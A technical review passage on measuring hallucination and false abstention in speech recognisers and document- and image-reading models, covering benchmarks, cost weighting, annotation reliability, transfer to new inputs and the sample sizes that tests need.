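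The threshold matters because a single setting can make almost any method look good. Borodin and colleagues tested OWSM with a range of constants added to the end token's score. With a constant of 4, the share of non-speech clips with words fell from 90.7% to 72.7%, and the word error rate on speech stayed at 8.19%. A constant of 12 would look best from the non-speech results alone because it removed all the invented text, but it raised the word error rate on speech to 89.69%, close to the 100% of a model that writes nothing.

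Zolkepli built a benchmark in which no single habit can succeed, because different groups of clips have opposite correct answers:

| Recordings | Clips | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | Nothing |
| Music | 600 | Nothing |
| Other sounds without speech | 1,168 | Nothing |
| Something repeated a known number of times | 1,440 | The same number of repeats |
| Speech mixed with noise | 1,200 | The transcript |
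| Malaysian speech | 4,694 | The transcript |
| Single phrases spoken alone | 88 | The phrase |
| Clear English audiobooks | 2,620 | The transcript |

A model that never outputs text would be right on the 1,810 clips in the first three rows and wrong on the other 10,042. Zolkepli's spoken test phrases add another contrast, because a stock phrase is an error when the model produces it over music but correct when someone says it.

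The repeated clips penalise models for writing too little or too much. The Mesolitica model that wrote nothing for 58.0% of them also wrote far too much for others. On the worst 5% of clips, it and the company's other model wrote at least 55 times as many repeats as the recording contained.

Zolkepli describes the five models in the comparison as lying on a line between quiet and accurate. The table pools the three kinds of non-speech clips:

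| Model | Non-speech clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.5% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| Mesolitica, built on large-v2 | 73.0% | 31.3% |
| Mesolitica, built on turbo | 16.7% | 41.1% |

Such a line would be expected if the models were equally good at telling speech from noise and differed only in how readily they stop. A model that stops more readily would write less over noise but lose more speech. But the pattern is loose, and it comes mainly from the gap between the two companies' models. Of OpenAI's three models, the one that writes most over noise recovers the fewest phrases. Of Mesolitica's two, the one that writes less over noise recovers more. Because some models are better on both measures, developers should compare whole curves where they can.

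### How counting rules change the result

On the 42 clips of room tone, Whisper large-v3 output words on 61.9% and at least a punctuation mark on all of them. Mesolitica's quieter model scored 16.7% on both measures. The gap between the models is therefore 45 percentage points if only words count and 83 if punctuation counts too. Both measures are useful, because a stray full stop does little harm to a reader, but a program that checks for empty transcripts will register it as speech. *AURA* (2026), a study of speech models, reports both rates. For the word rate, it cleans the output with Whisper's normaliser and counts only clips that still contain text.

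Normalisers can also hide inventions. The one that Borodin and colleagues used left the results of 13 of 15 models unchanged but lowered OWSM's rate by 6.67 percentage points. It discarded outputs that consisted only of a sound tag, a number or text in the wrong script. A tag such as "[music]" may correctly describe the clip, but a number that nobody said is an invention. For models that write gap marks, it would be clearer to count empty outputs, marks and words separately. Writing "[inaudible]" for a recording of an empty room is still an error, because it implies that someone spoke, but it is a milder error than making up a sentence.

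A few bad clips can greatly raise an average error rate. One Mesolitica model had a word error rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech, which fell to 33.9% when Zolkepli left out the roughly 1% of clips where the model looped, repeating the same text. Loops can have this effect because there is no limit to how many words a model can insert. In a test of 100 clips with ten words each, a single clip that ends in 270 repeated words adds 27 percentage points to the error rate. A median or a separate count of loops shows what the model does on a typical clip, but the loops still belong in the report.

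Small tests give imprecise failure rates. Large-v3 failed on 26 of 42 clips, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 47% to 75%. The true uncertainty is larger because the clips are six background noises, each cut to seven lengths, and so aren't independent. Even a model with no failures on 42 independent clips could have a true failure rate of 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clips with no failures.

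### How much a lost word should count

When one method invents less and another loses less, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Borodin and colleagues express this choice as a cost index:

C = F + κD

F is the number of invented words per minute of non-speech audio, D is the number of deleted words per minute of speech, and κ (kappa) is the weight of a deletion. They fixed the methods and the weights in advance, then ran five versions of Whisper small once on 300 non-speech and 300 speech clips. None of these clips shared a source recording or a speaker with the data they had used for training and tuning. Four of the versions scored as follows:

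| Version | F | D | Cost at κ = 0.5 | Cost at κ = 1 | Cost at κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| Constant of 5 added to the end token | 10.1 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| Retrained output row | 4.3 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 37.3 | 70.4 |
| Classifier's direction added to the row | 35.4 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 52.8 | 70.1 |

The unmodified model and the one with the constant cost the same when

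32.5 + 1.6κ = 10.1 + 17.6κ

which gives κ = 22.4/16.0 = 1.4. Below that, the constant is better, and above it, the unmodified model is. By the same calculation, the retrained row becomes the best choice only if κ is below 0.38, which is outside the range that Borodin and colleagues tested.

The weight depends on the recordings as well as on the harm, because F and D refer to different kinds of audio:

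κ = (minutes of speech / minutes of non-speech) × (harm of a deleted word / harm of an invented word)

Suppose a clinic's recordings contain four minutes of speech for every minute of pauses. If both errors are equally harmful, κ is 4, and the combined error is 38.9 for the unmodified model and 80.5 with the constant. The constant is better only if the clinic considers an invented word at least 2.9 times as harmful as a lost one. The risk of an invented allergy might well justify that weighting, but a lost "not" can be as dangerous, so neither version looks like a good choice for a clinic.

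A subtitler can delete a false caption in a second but has to listen and type to replace a missing one, so suppose a lost word counts three times as much as an invented one. In a nature documentary with three minutes of wind and music for every minute of narration, κ is 1/3 × 3 = 1, and the constant is better. In a chat show with nine minutes of talk for every minute of applause, κ is 9 × 3 = 27, and the unmodified model is much better. The same subtitler should therefore use different settings for the two programmes.

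The index has no error margins, so the order near the crossover is uncertain. It also doesn't count misheard words or anything the model invents while someone is speaking. The comparison leaves out separate detectors, which did better than these edits in earlier tests.

An average can also hide whose speech the model drops most often. The version with the retrained row returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of clips with loud noise and 38.7% of clips with accented speakers. Developers should therefore report false abstention separately for each speaker group and recording condition.

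The last row of the table shows why the final test needs new clips. Adding the classifier's direction removed all invented text from the transcripts of the clips used in development, but on the new clips, that version invented slightly more words per minute than the unmodified model.

### Guessing inside readable text

On an empty recording, every word in the transcript is invented, so a program can count them. A program can't do this when the recording contains speech because, as Borodin and colleagues note, no automatic method reliably separates an invented word from a misheard one. People can listen and mark the inventions instead. In *HALAS* (2026), a set of difficult recordings with human annotations, between 21.4% and 43.8% of recordings had invented text, depending on the recogniser. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its marked inventions,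 so a list of known phrases would miss many of the rest.

Another approach is to test the model on printed text that its language prior makes unlikely. On an ordinary page, reading a word and guessing it usually give the same result, so a model that guesses can look accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's prior makes "problem" a million times as likely as "prbolem". If the page clearly shows "prbolem", the image might be 100,000 times as likely under that spelling. Overall, "problem" would still be ten times as likely, and the model would write it.

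*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) applied this method to Ancient Greek and Arabic. It compared two conventional text recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, with five image models that write text token by token. On scans of printed editions, neither type was consistently more accurate. In Greek, Kraken and the image model LightOnOCR-1B both had a median character error rate of 4.1%, and Tesseract did worse than most of the image models.

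The researchers then altered the characters or the word order of texts, rendered the result as clean pages and scored each system against the altered version. The table gives the rise in median character error rate, in percentage points, at the strongest level of alteration:

| Alteration | Systems | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Image models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
| Characters | Conventional recognisers | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
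| Word order | Image models | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.7 |
| Word order | Conventional recognisers | 0.0 to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.0 |

In both languages, even the least affected image model did worse on altered characters than either conventional recogniser. Changing the word order had little effect, perhaps because each word still looked familiar.

These results fit the idea that the models replace odd strings with likely ones, but unfamiliar strings may just be harder to read. To separate the two explanations on the real Greek scans, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each written token with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, fluent but wrong words depended less on the image than single-letter confusions did, as one would expect of guesses. In Qwen3-VL-8B, such words depended more on the image, so a fluent wrong word does not prove that the model ignored the page.

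Extra words in a transcript are not always invented. In the same study, page numbers, running heads and similar material accounted for 31.7% of Kraken's errors in Greek. Most of this text was on the page, and Kraken had read it correctly, but the reference transcripts left it out.

### Silent corrections

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on modern text. They made 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and changed about 5% of the characters. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, replaced others with random characters, or swapped in similar-looking characters. Every character stayed legible, unlike in the benchmark by He and colleagues.

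Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for conventional recognisers, by 0.10 to 3.42 points for image models specialised in reading documents, and by up to 6.90 points for general image models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general models, as its rate rose by at most 0.23 points.

The paper also reports how often systems restored the original spelling of a scrambled word, from 0% for Tesseract to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B. It describes these figures as shares of all the altered words, but they must be shares of the errors, because the categories add up to 100% and none covers correct transcriptions. olmOCR-2-7B got only 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so it silently corrected about 2.8% of all scrambled words. InternVL3.5-4B, which made the most errors, silently corrected about 4.8%.

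When a page contained scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. On an average page of 599 words, that is about 16 errors in unaltered words and fewer than two in scrambled ones. The rise in word error rate is therefore a poor measure of silent correction, and developers who want to measure silent correction should count restored spellings directly.

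In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking characters. It never did so for words made of random letters, which give the prior nothing to restore. Of the 20 scrambled words it corrected, 19 were in the quarter of scrambled words whose internal vectors were closest to those for the normal spelling. Sometimes the model returned a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" when the highlighted word was an altered "Leonardo".

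Telling the model to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing reduced the increase in word error rate caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points, but raised the error rate on normal pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

The main scores also exclude pages on which a system failed completely, for example by refusing, looping or returning almost no text. Gemma4-E2B failed in this way on 29.6% of the Chinese pages. Excluding these pages makes sense for studying altered spelling, but in a test of abstention it would leave false abstentions out of the score.

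### Invented names in an archive

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on real pages instead of artificially altered ones. The 175 pages come from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most are typewritten reports, and the microfilm scans are very noisy. Historians and human rights investigators use such records to identify victims, so a wrong name can do serious harm.

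| System | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR, a specialised image model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR, a conventional recogniser | 5.74% | 10.23% |

Qwen 3.6 was the best system on a typical page, but its average was slightly worse than DocTR's because it failed badly on a few pages. Some image models skipped large parts of a page, and others fell into loops, often at long rows of dots.

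Unlike these failures, others hardly raise the error rate. Image models added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear, and replaced one person or country with another. On a page of 2,000 characters, changing "Juan" to "José" adds only 0.15 percentage points to the character error rate. Gardella and colleagues recommend labelling names, dates and identifiers in the reference transcripts and scoring them separately.

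The models had instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable, but most of those the researchers examined wrote plausible words where no text was recoverable. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' language priors. The instructions also included the country and period, which may have helped the models guess suitable words. The study describes examples without counting them, so it doesn't show how often these errors happen.

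### Who decides what is readable

Scoring abstention on real documents requires deciding what the model should have been able to read. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian prescriptions, has annotators label each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. Filling in a field that is not visible counts as a fabrication. Leaving a partial or blurred field empty counts as a miss, because the annotators judged the information recoverable. Two annotators gave identical answers 96% of the time.

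Annotators find it harder to agree on worse images. In *DDVR-Net* (2026), two trained annotators independently marked up historical pages. They agreed slightly less on whether each character was clear, partly degraded or severely degraded (Cohen's kappa of 0.86) than on what the character was (0.91). On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

When annotators disagree, the rule for combining their answers affects the model's score. *Reading the Unreadable* (2026) counts text in a degraded image as recoverable if at least one annotator reads it correctly, as checked against a sharper version of the image. In the two groups of text that met this standard, every annotator who tried was right on only 71.9% and 73.6% of the items. A model that abstained on the rest would make false abstentions under this rule, but not under one that required all the readers to succeed. The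 one-reader rule is suitable for finding the limits of what anyone can recover, but less suitable for deciding when a model should guess, because it also counts readers who guess correctly from context.

Annotators also need to work from the same image the model receives. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten participants read 99.7% of the text hidden in the contours of images at 512 by 512 pixels and none of it at 64 by 64. Software often shrinks a page before passing it to a model, as Karamolegkou and colleagues did with pages above about a million pixels. An annotator looking at the full scan may then label a word as readable when it is illegible in the smaller copy.

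Automatic labels also contain errors. *Hawkeye* (2026) compares GPT-5's transcripts of hard-to-read text with a human expert's. On video, the two matched exactly in 80.0% of cases, but on photographs GPT-5 tended to leave out dense text and text in non-Latin scripts. If developers used such transcripts as the reference, a model that read the missing text correctly would appear to have invented it.

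Simple rules for detecting invented text can raise many false alarms. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), an automatic rule flagged 185 transcripts from one speech recogniser, and a language model acting as judge confirmed invented text in one of them. For a second recogniser, the judge confirmed 8 of 116. The judge also found two cases of invented text among 700 of the second recogniser's transcripts that the rule had not flagged.

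Language-model judges tend to err toward flagging correct output as wrong, as GPT-5.5 did when Ahmed and colleagues used it to count mirages. Two studies outside transcription give figures. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers AI agents doing industrial tasks, a judge missed 12 of the failures people had found and flagged 36 cases people considered correct. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini missed 0.46% of the wrong answers to factual questions but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Rejecting hedged answers is a particular problem when testing abstention, because a careful model hedges more often.

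Such a judge also makes good and bad models look more alike. Suppose that one model invents text in 2% of its outputs and another in 10%. With GPT-5-mini's error rates, the judge would report

0.02 × 0.995 + 0.98 × 0.085 = 10.3%

for the first model and 17.6% for the second. A fivefold difference would look like a factor of 1.7.

*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about audio, first has people label a sample of answers and measures how well they agree. The researchers then compare an automatic judge's labels with the human ones, rewrite the judge's instructions where the labels differ, and measure the agreement again. Developers who follow this procedure should set aside some labelled answers for a final check, since instructions revised to fit one sample can work poorly on new answers.

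## Testing whether abstention carries over to new kinds of input

Suppose an image model declines to answer every time it receives a black image. It may have learned to check whether the picture contains the answer, or only that black pixels call for a refusal. Both rules give a perfect score on black images, but the second is useless when a user sends a white page, a close-up of a thumb or somebody else's X-ray. To find out which rule a model has learned, developers have to test it on input that differs from its training examples. The input can differ in several ways:

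| What changes | In speech | In pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The recording or document | Another call to the same helpline | Another receipt from the same shop |
| The domain | Court hearings instead of audiobooks | Circuit diagrams instead of invoices |
| The language or speaker | Korean instead of English, or a strong accent | Arabic script, or a new person's handwriting |
| The type of damage | Echo instead of hiss | Blur instead of ink blots |
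| How the input goes missing | A microphone that cuts out halfway through | A wrong attachment instead of a blank one |

A model can cope with one of these changes and fail on another, so each needs its own test.

### From blanks to wrong pictures

The most direct evidence comes from TIDE, the training method in which an image model practises declining blank and wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the decline stage on different combinations of examples and gave each version the same 500 questions. All of these results are for one seed of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

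| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | Mirages, wrong image of another kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right image only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and same-kind wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Right and other-kind wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
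| Right and both kinds of wrong | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blanks but barely reduced them on wrong images. Training on right images alone had already raised the mirage rate on wrong images of the same kind from the original model's 37.2% to 93.6%, so the blanks did not cause that increase. The model trained on blanks also never declined a valid question. It probably learned to recognise a black rectangle, which doesn't require comparing the picture with the question.

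Training on wrong images of the same kind, such as the wrong invoice, was more useful than training on images of another kind, such as a street photograph. A model trained on the same kind had a mirage rate of 5.0% on images of another kind, slightly lower than the model trained on that other kind. The model trained on images of another kind had a mirage rate of 47.8% on wrong images of the same kind. A likely reason is that a model can reject a street photograph without reading anything in it, but has to check the details to reject the wrong invoice. Checking the details also lets it reject a street photograph.

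The results for blanks fit less well with the idea that the model learned to detect whether evidence is present. A black image contains no evidence, so it should be the easiest case for a model that had learned this. Yet the versions trained on a single kind of wrong image still gave mirages on more than 60% of blanks, and the version trained on both kinds did so on 21.8%. The rate was 100% after training on right images alone, so some abstention carried over to blanks, but the model did not learn a general rule about missing evidence.

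How closely a wrong image of the same kind resembles the right one also matters. Ahmed and colleagues measured this resemblance with a separate image network. One version with the full training gave mirages on 1.8% of the least similar images, 10.8% of the middle group and 37.5% of the most similar. Part of this pattern comes from the subject matter, because chest X-rays look much alike and are concentrated in the most similar group. When the researchers compared images within each source, the three rates were much closer, at 14.6%, 11.7% and 22.6%.

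The version trained to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image declined about 60% of the time when given blank or wrong images from three sources of documents and street signs. It did so because the questions from those sources resembled the templates in its training. On the other seven sources, it declined at most 5% of the time. A developer who tested it only on documents would have wrongly concluded that it had partly learned to check the picture.

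### New subjects

Ahmed and colleagues tested new domains by retraining the decline stage with each of their ten sources left out in turn, using three seeds per source. The mirage rate on the left-out source averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the model trained on all ten. The rate was lower than the original model's in all 30 runs, and in 29 of them the difference was larger than chance would explain. Most of the remaining mirages were on chest X-rays.

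This is good evidence that the skill doesn't depend on having seen the subject before, but the test is easier than it sounds. Two of the ten sources contain chest X-rays and two contain document pages, so the training set often still included a source similar to the held-out one. The input was also missing in the same three ways as before. Blank images make up a third of the test and the model declines to answer for nearly all of them, so its mirage rate on wrong images alone would be about 13.5%.

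Ahmed and colleagues ran a more independent test on 1,028 questions from MMStar, a multiple-choice set that people checked to make sure each question needs its picture. They chose the wrong pictures by a different procedure, using MMStar's own categories. Without further training, TIDE cut the mirage rate on MMStar from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right pictures was 56.7%, against 56.3% for the original model. This result comes from a single seed. The same trained version had a mirage rate of 14.4% on the study's own test, so MMStar's wrong pictures are probably easier to spot. The blank images were again black, and nobody has reported how the model responds to a white page or a photograph taken with the lens cap on.

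The training did not make the model read valid pictures more accurately. On HallusionBench, which tests whether optical illusions or prior expectations cause models to misread pictures, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

### Should a model decline a blurred picture?

Ahmed and colleagues also blurred the right pictures by increasing amounts, a type of damage absent from the training recipe. The version trained with only the decline stage declined 22.2% of the clear pictures and 74.8% of the most blurred ones. The version trained with both stages declined 29.2% and 63.0%, respectively. The original model's refusal rate rose much less.

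Whether a model should decline to answer a question about a blurred picture depends on the question. It should decline to transcribe a number plate that is too blurred to read, but heavy blur may not matter if the question is whether the photograph shows a beach. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues counted these refusals as neither right nor wrong. A proper test would ask people which questions they could still answer from the blurred pictures. If they could answer 200 of the 500 questions at the heaviest blur, only 300 would be unanswerable, so at least 74 of the refusals from a model that declined 374 questions (74.8%) would be false abstentions.

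The model may have refused more often because it detected that the details it needed were gone, or because it declines anything that looks unlike its training pictures. Testing it with changes that leave a picture readable, such as inverted colours or a quarter turn, could separate the two explanations. If refusals rise just as much for those changes, the model is reacting to unfamiliarity.

The wording of a refusal can also be wrong for a new kind of input. TIDE has two refusal sentences, one for blank images and one for wrong images, and neither is true of a blurred picture of the right invoice. The second could lead a user to look for another file when they only need to retake the photograph.

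### New recordings and speakers

Recognisers that have not been trained to abstain invent text much more often on some types of recording than on others. Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify the errors of 20 recognisers on speech from a range of settings. It labelled 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of audiobook readings as containing invented text, compared with 10.1% for meeting clips and 15.8% for recordings made in homes. For Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, the figures were 0.7% for audiobooks, 14.9% for meetings and 37.1% for US Supreme Court hearings. The exact rates are uncertain because the classifier's labels matched a human annotator's on 60% of a difficult sample, where two people agreed on 71%.

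The researchers also measured each collection's distance from the audiobooks by comparing the average internal vectors that each produced in a neural network. Across the collections, this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in invented text. Collections farther from the audiobooks also tend to be noisier and harder to transcribe, so the correlation does not prove that unfamiliarity causes the inventions. Still, a test on audiobooks reveals little about how often a model will invent text on other recordings. wav2vec2 invented nothing on the audiobooks, slightly better than Whisper large-v3, but invented text on 22.7% of meeting clips, more than twice Whisper's rate.

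The retrained end-token row for Whisper small is the best-tested example of abstention training in speech. Borodin and colleagues found that, on 300 new clips without speech, it reduced the share of clips transcribed with invented words from 91.7% to 3.3%. The retrained model produced no words for clips of silence, music, sound effects or city noise.

The retrained model stopped on new noises, but it also stopped on speech. The original Whisper small lost far less speech in the same test, so retraining probably caused the false silence. The false-silence rates were 8.0% on clean speech, 42.7% on very noisy speech and 38.7% on accented speech. These rates are consistent with groups of 75 clips, which would give 95% intervals of about 4–16%, 32–54% and 28–50%. The rates for noisy and accented speech are therefore too close to rank, but both are clearly higher than the rate for clean speech.

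A result for one model size also does not predict the result for another. Borodin and colleagues applied the same recipe to six sizes of Whisper and ran each on 100 clips of spontaneous speech. The medium model returned no empty transcripts, base returned 2, small 5, tiny 22, large-v3 25 and turbo 27.

Training on wholly blank clips also doesn't reliably teach a model to stop once it has started inventing text. Borodin and colleagues tested this by feeding each model its own invented transcripts and comparing the end token's logit with the highest logit among the other tokens at each position. In large-v3, retraining raised the end token's logit at the first position from 4.9 below the highest alternative to 9.8 above it, but thirty tokens in, it was still 4.8 below. A pause after real speech presents this harder case, because the model is already partway through a transcript when the speech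 stops.

Small changes to the audio around a phrase also matter. Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone before and after each spoken phrase, as a phone or meeting system might. Whisper large-v3's recovery rate fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%, but that of Mesolitica's quietest model fell from 41.1% to 35.4%. Results on audio without a voice are just as sensitive to the choice of recordings. Zolkepli's best model wrote almost nothing over room tone but still wrote words on nearly half of the real recordings without a voice, even though its training included similar recordings.

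### New types of noise

Some published gains come from tests that do not measure transfer. Huang and colleagues tested their placeholder model on white noise at the same four levels they used in training, so its gains do not show how it would handle traffic, echo or a second speaker.

White noise may be a fairly easy case. Atwany and colleagues found that it increased errors and made-up text in Whisper and a similar family of models by about 142%, while changes in pitch and speed increased them by about 242%.

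Artificial mixtures also leave out some features of real recordings. People raise their voices and speak differently in a noisy room, as Zolkepli notes, so adding noise to a calm recording does not reproduce how they would have sounded there. Zolkepli's benchmark also has no telephone-quality audio, which lacks the higher frequencies and is used by many call centres.

### New languages

The end-token row that Borodin and colleagues trained on English did not transfer reliably to other languages, so they trained another for Whisper small using seven language settings. They tested it on non-speech clips with eight other language settings. With the new row, the model wrote words on 1.5–3.0% of the clips in seven of the eight. In Korean, the rate fell from 92% to 13.3%.

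Those figures cover only non-speech clips. In a broader test, the researchers used 40 clips from each of 15 languages for training and 60 others for testing, and also measured how much speech each model lost:

| Model | Non-speech clips with words, average | Speech clips emptied, median language |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 81.8% → 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Whisper turbo | 77.6% → 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Whisper small | 79.0% → 2.0% | 47.5% |
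| Whisper medium | 75.0% → 0.3% | 84.2% |

The medium model did best of these on non-speech clips, but it dropped most of the speech. Some languages also had worse results than the average across languages suggests. After retraining, large-v3 still wrote words on 20.0% of the non-speech clips in Portuguese, and the base model did so on 46.7% in Korean.

This test covers new clips in languages from the training set, so it does not show how the model would perform in a sixteenth language. Mesolitica's Malay models did very badly in other languages when Zolkepli tested them on 58 languages, with 20 clips in each. In the median language, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 0.075, while the two Malay models had rates of 1.05 and 1.26, which is more than one error per character. One of the two still matched large-v3's word error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks, so a developer who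 checked only English would have missed the problem. The blank clips in their training may not be the cause, since specialising in one language can make a model worse at others even without such clips.

### Do internal signals travel better?

A model's internal vectors might provide a signal for when to abstain that carries over to new kinds of input better than its output does. In Whisper, a simple classifier trained on those vectors separated speech from non-speech almost perfectly, but it may have partly learned to recognize the sound of the collections the clips came from. A better test would leave one noise collection and one speech collection out of training, then test the classifier on those two.

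Image detectors have trouble with the same pictures as models trained to abstain. SigLIP is a network that scores how similar a picture and a question are. Using that score, it achieved 0.992 at separating right pictures from black ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It achieved 0.963 when the wrong pictures were of a different kind from the right ones and 0.818 when they were of the same kind. SigLIP had not been trained to decline anything, so much of the difficulty must lie in the pictures rather than in gaps in the training set.

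A useful signal still needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one set of questions can give a different false abstention rate on a similar set. Ahmed and colleagues set several detectors to a false abstention rate of 10% on one set, then ran them on another from the same ten sources. The rate rose to 13.4% for both SigLIP and a classifier on the internal vectors of a single layer, and to 28.4% for another version of that classifier.

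They also ran the code that Ben-Levi and colleagues had released for detecting mirages from internal vectors. As scored by a text-only judge, it left a mirage rate of 13.1% with 26.8% false abstention, compared with 6.4% and 22.2% for TIDE's decline stage. The vectors evidently contain much of the information a model needs. However, the comparison used familiar sources, so it does not show which method would work better on a new one.

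### A protocol for the test

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Split the material by source recording or document before making any examples. Zolkepli did this because a dozen clips can come from one phone call. Borodin and colleagues also compared audio fingerprints and speakers, then deliberately slipped a training clip into the test set to confirm that their software would refuse to run.

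2. Hold out whole types of damage and whole ways for input to go missing. For example, train on hiss and test on echo, or train on black images and test on white pages. Retraining with one type left out at a time, as in TIDE's ablation, shows which types protect against others.

3. Freeze the model, the threshold and the scoring rules, then run the final test once. Without fresh clips, Borodin and colleagues would have missed that adding the classifier's direction to the end token's row no longer suppressed invented text.

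4. Include real failures, and collect them with more than one model. When Zolkepli gathered recordings on which Whisper large-v3 had looped, turbo looped on only 17.2% of them. A test set built from one model's failures makes other models look better than they are.

5. Include input that is unusual but readable, such as accented speech, one-word replies, faint handwriting, odd spellings and people who really do say "thank you for watching". Here every abstention is a mistake, and a high rate suggests that the model declines whatever is unfamiliar.

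6. Repeat the training with several seeds and report each result. TIDE's false abstention rate varied so much between seeds that one run could support almost any conclusion about the cost.

7. Retest after any later training or other change to the model. In TIDE's ablation, ordinary training on right pictures raised mirages on blanks from 72.4% to 100%. Doubling the length of the decline stage reduced false abstention from 22.2% to 7.8%, but raised mirages on same-kind wrong pictures from 17.8% to 29.0%. Compressing the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight made little difference to its mirage rate.

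The retest should cover every type of missing input. Running TIDE's two stages in reverse order undid Qwen's refusals of wrong images but not of black ones, so Qwen would still have passed a quick check with a black image.

### How many clips a test needs

If a model invents text on a share p of silent clips, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

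(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

For 300 clips without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, p, is 1%. A service that receives 100,000 silent clips a day could therefore pass the test and still invent text for 1,000 of them. A developer would need about 3,000 clips without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

The formula assumes independent clips. Clips from the same recording share a microphone, a room and often a speaker, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If there are m clips per recording and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of clips is

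n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 300 clips come from 30 recordings, with ten clips each. If ρ is 0.5, the clips count as about 55 independent clips, and the failure rate could be as high as 5%. If all the clips from a recording succeed or fail together, they count as only 30, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. We can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it is safer to count recordings instead of clips.

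Borodin and colleagues report that their retrained rows produced no words on any of 630 non-speech clips during development. If the clips are independent, this puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of producing words on such clips. The full set of 1,060 clips, including speech, came from 869 recordings, so clips that share a recording should not change that limit much. The more serious limitation is that the natural sounds came from only a few collections, and testing more clips from those would not show how the model behaves on sounds from other collections.

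Comparing how often two models falsely abstain takes more clips. Suppose one model falsely abstains on 2% of readable clips and another on 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,140 clips for each model, or fewer if both models transcribe the same clips. Making the same comparison for accented speakers takes that many clips of accented speech.

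By the same arithmetic, a model that passes in ten domains chosen at random could still fail in as many as 26% of all domains.
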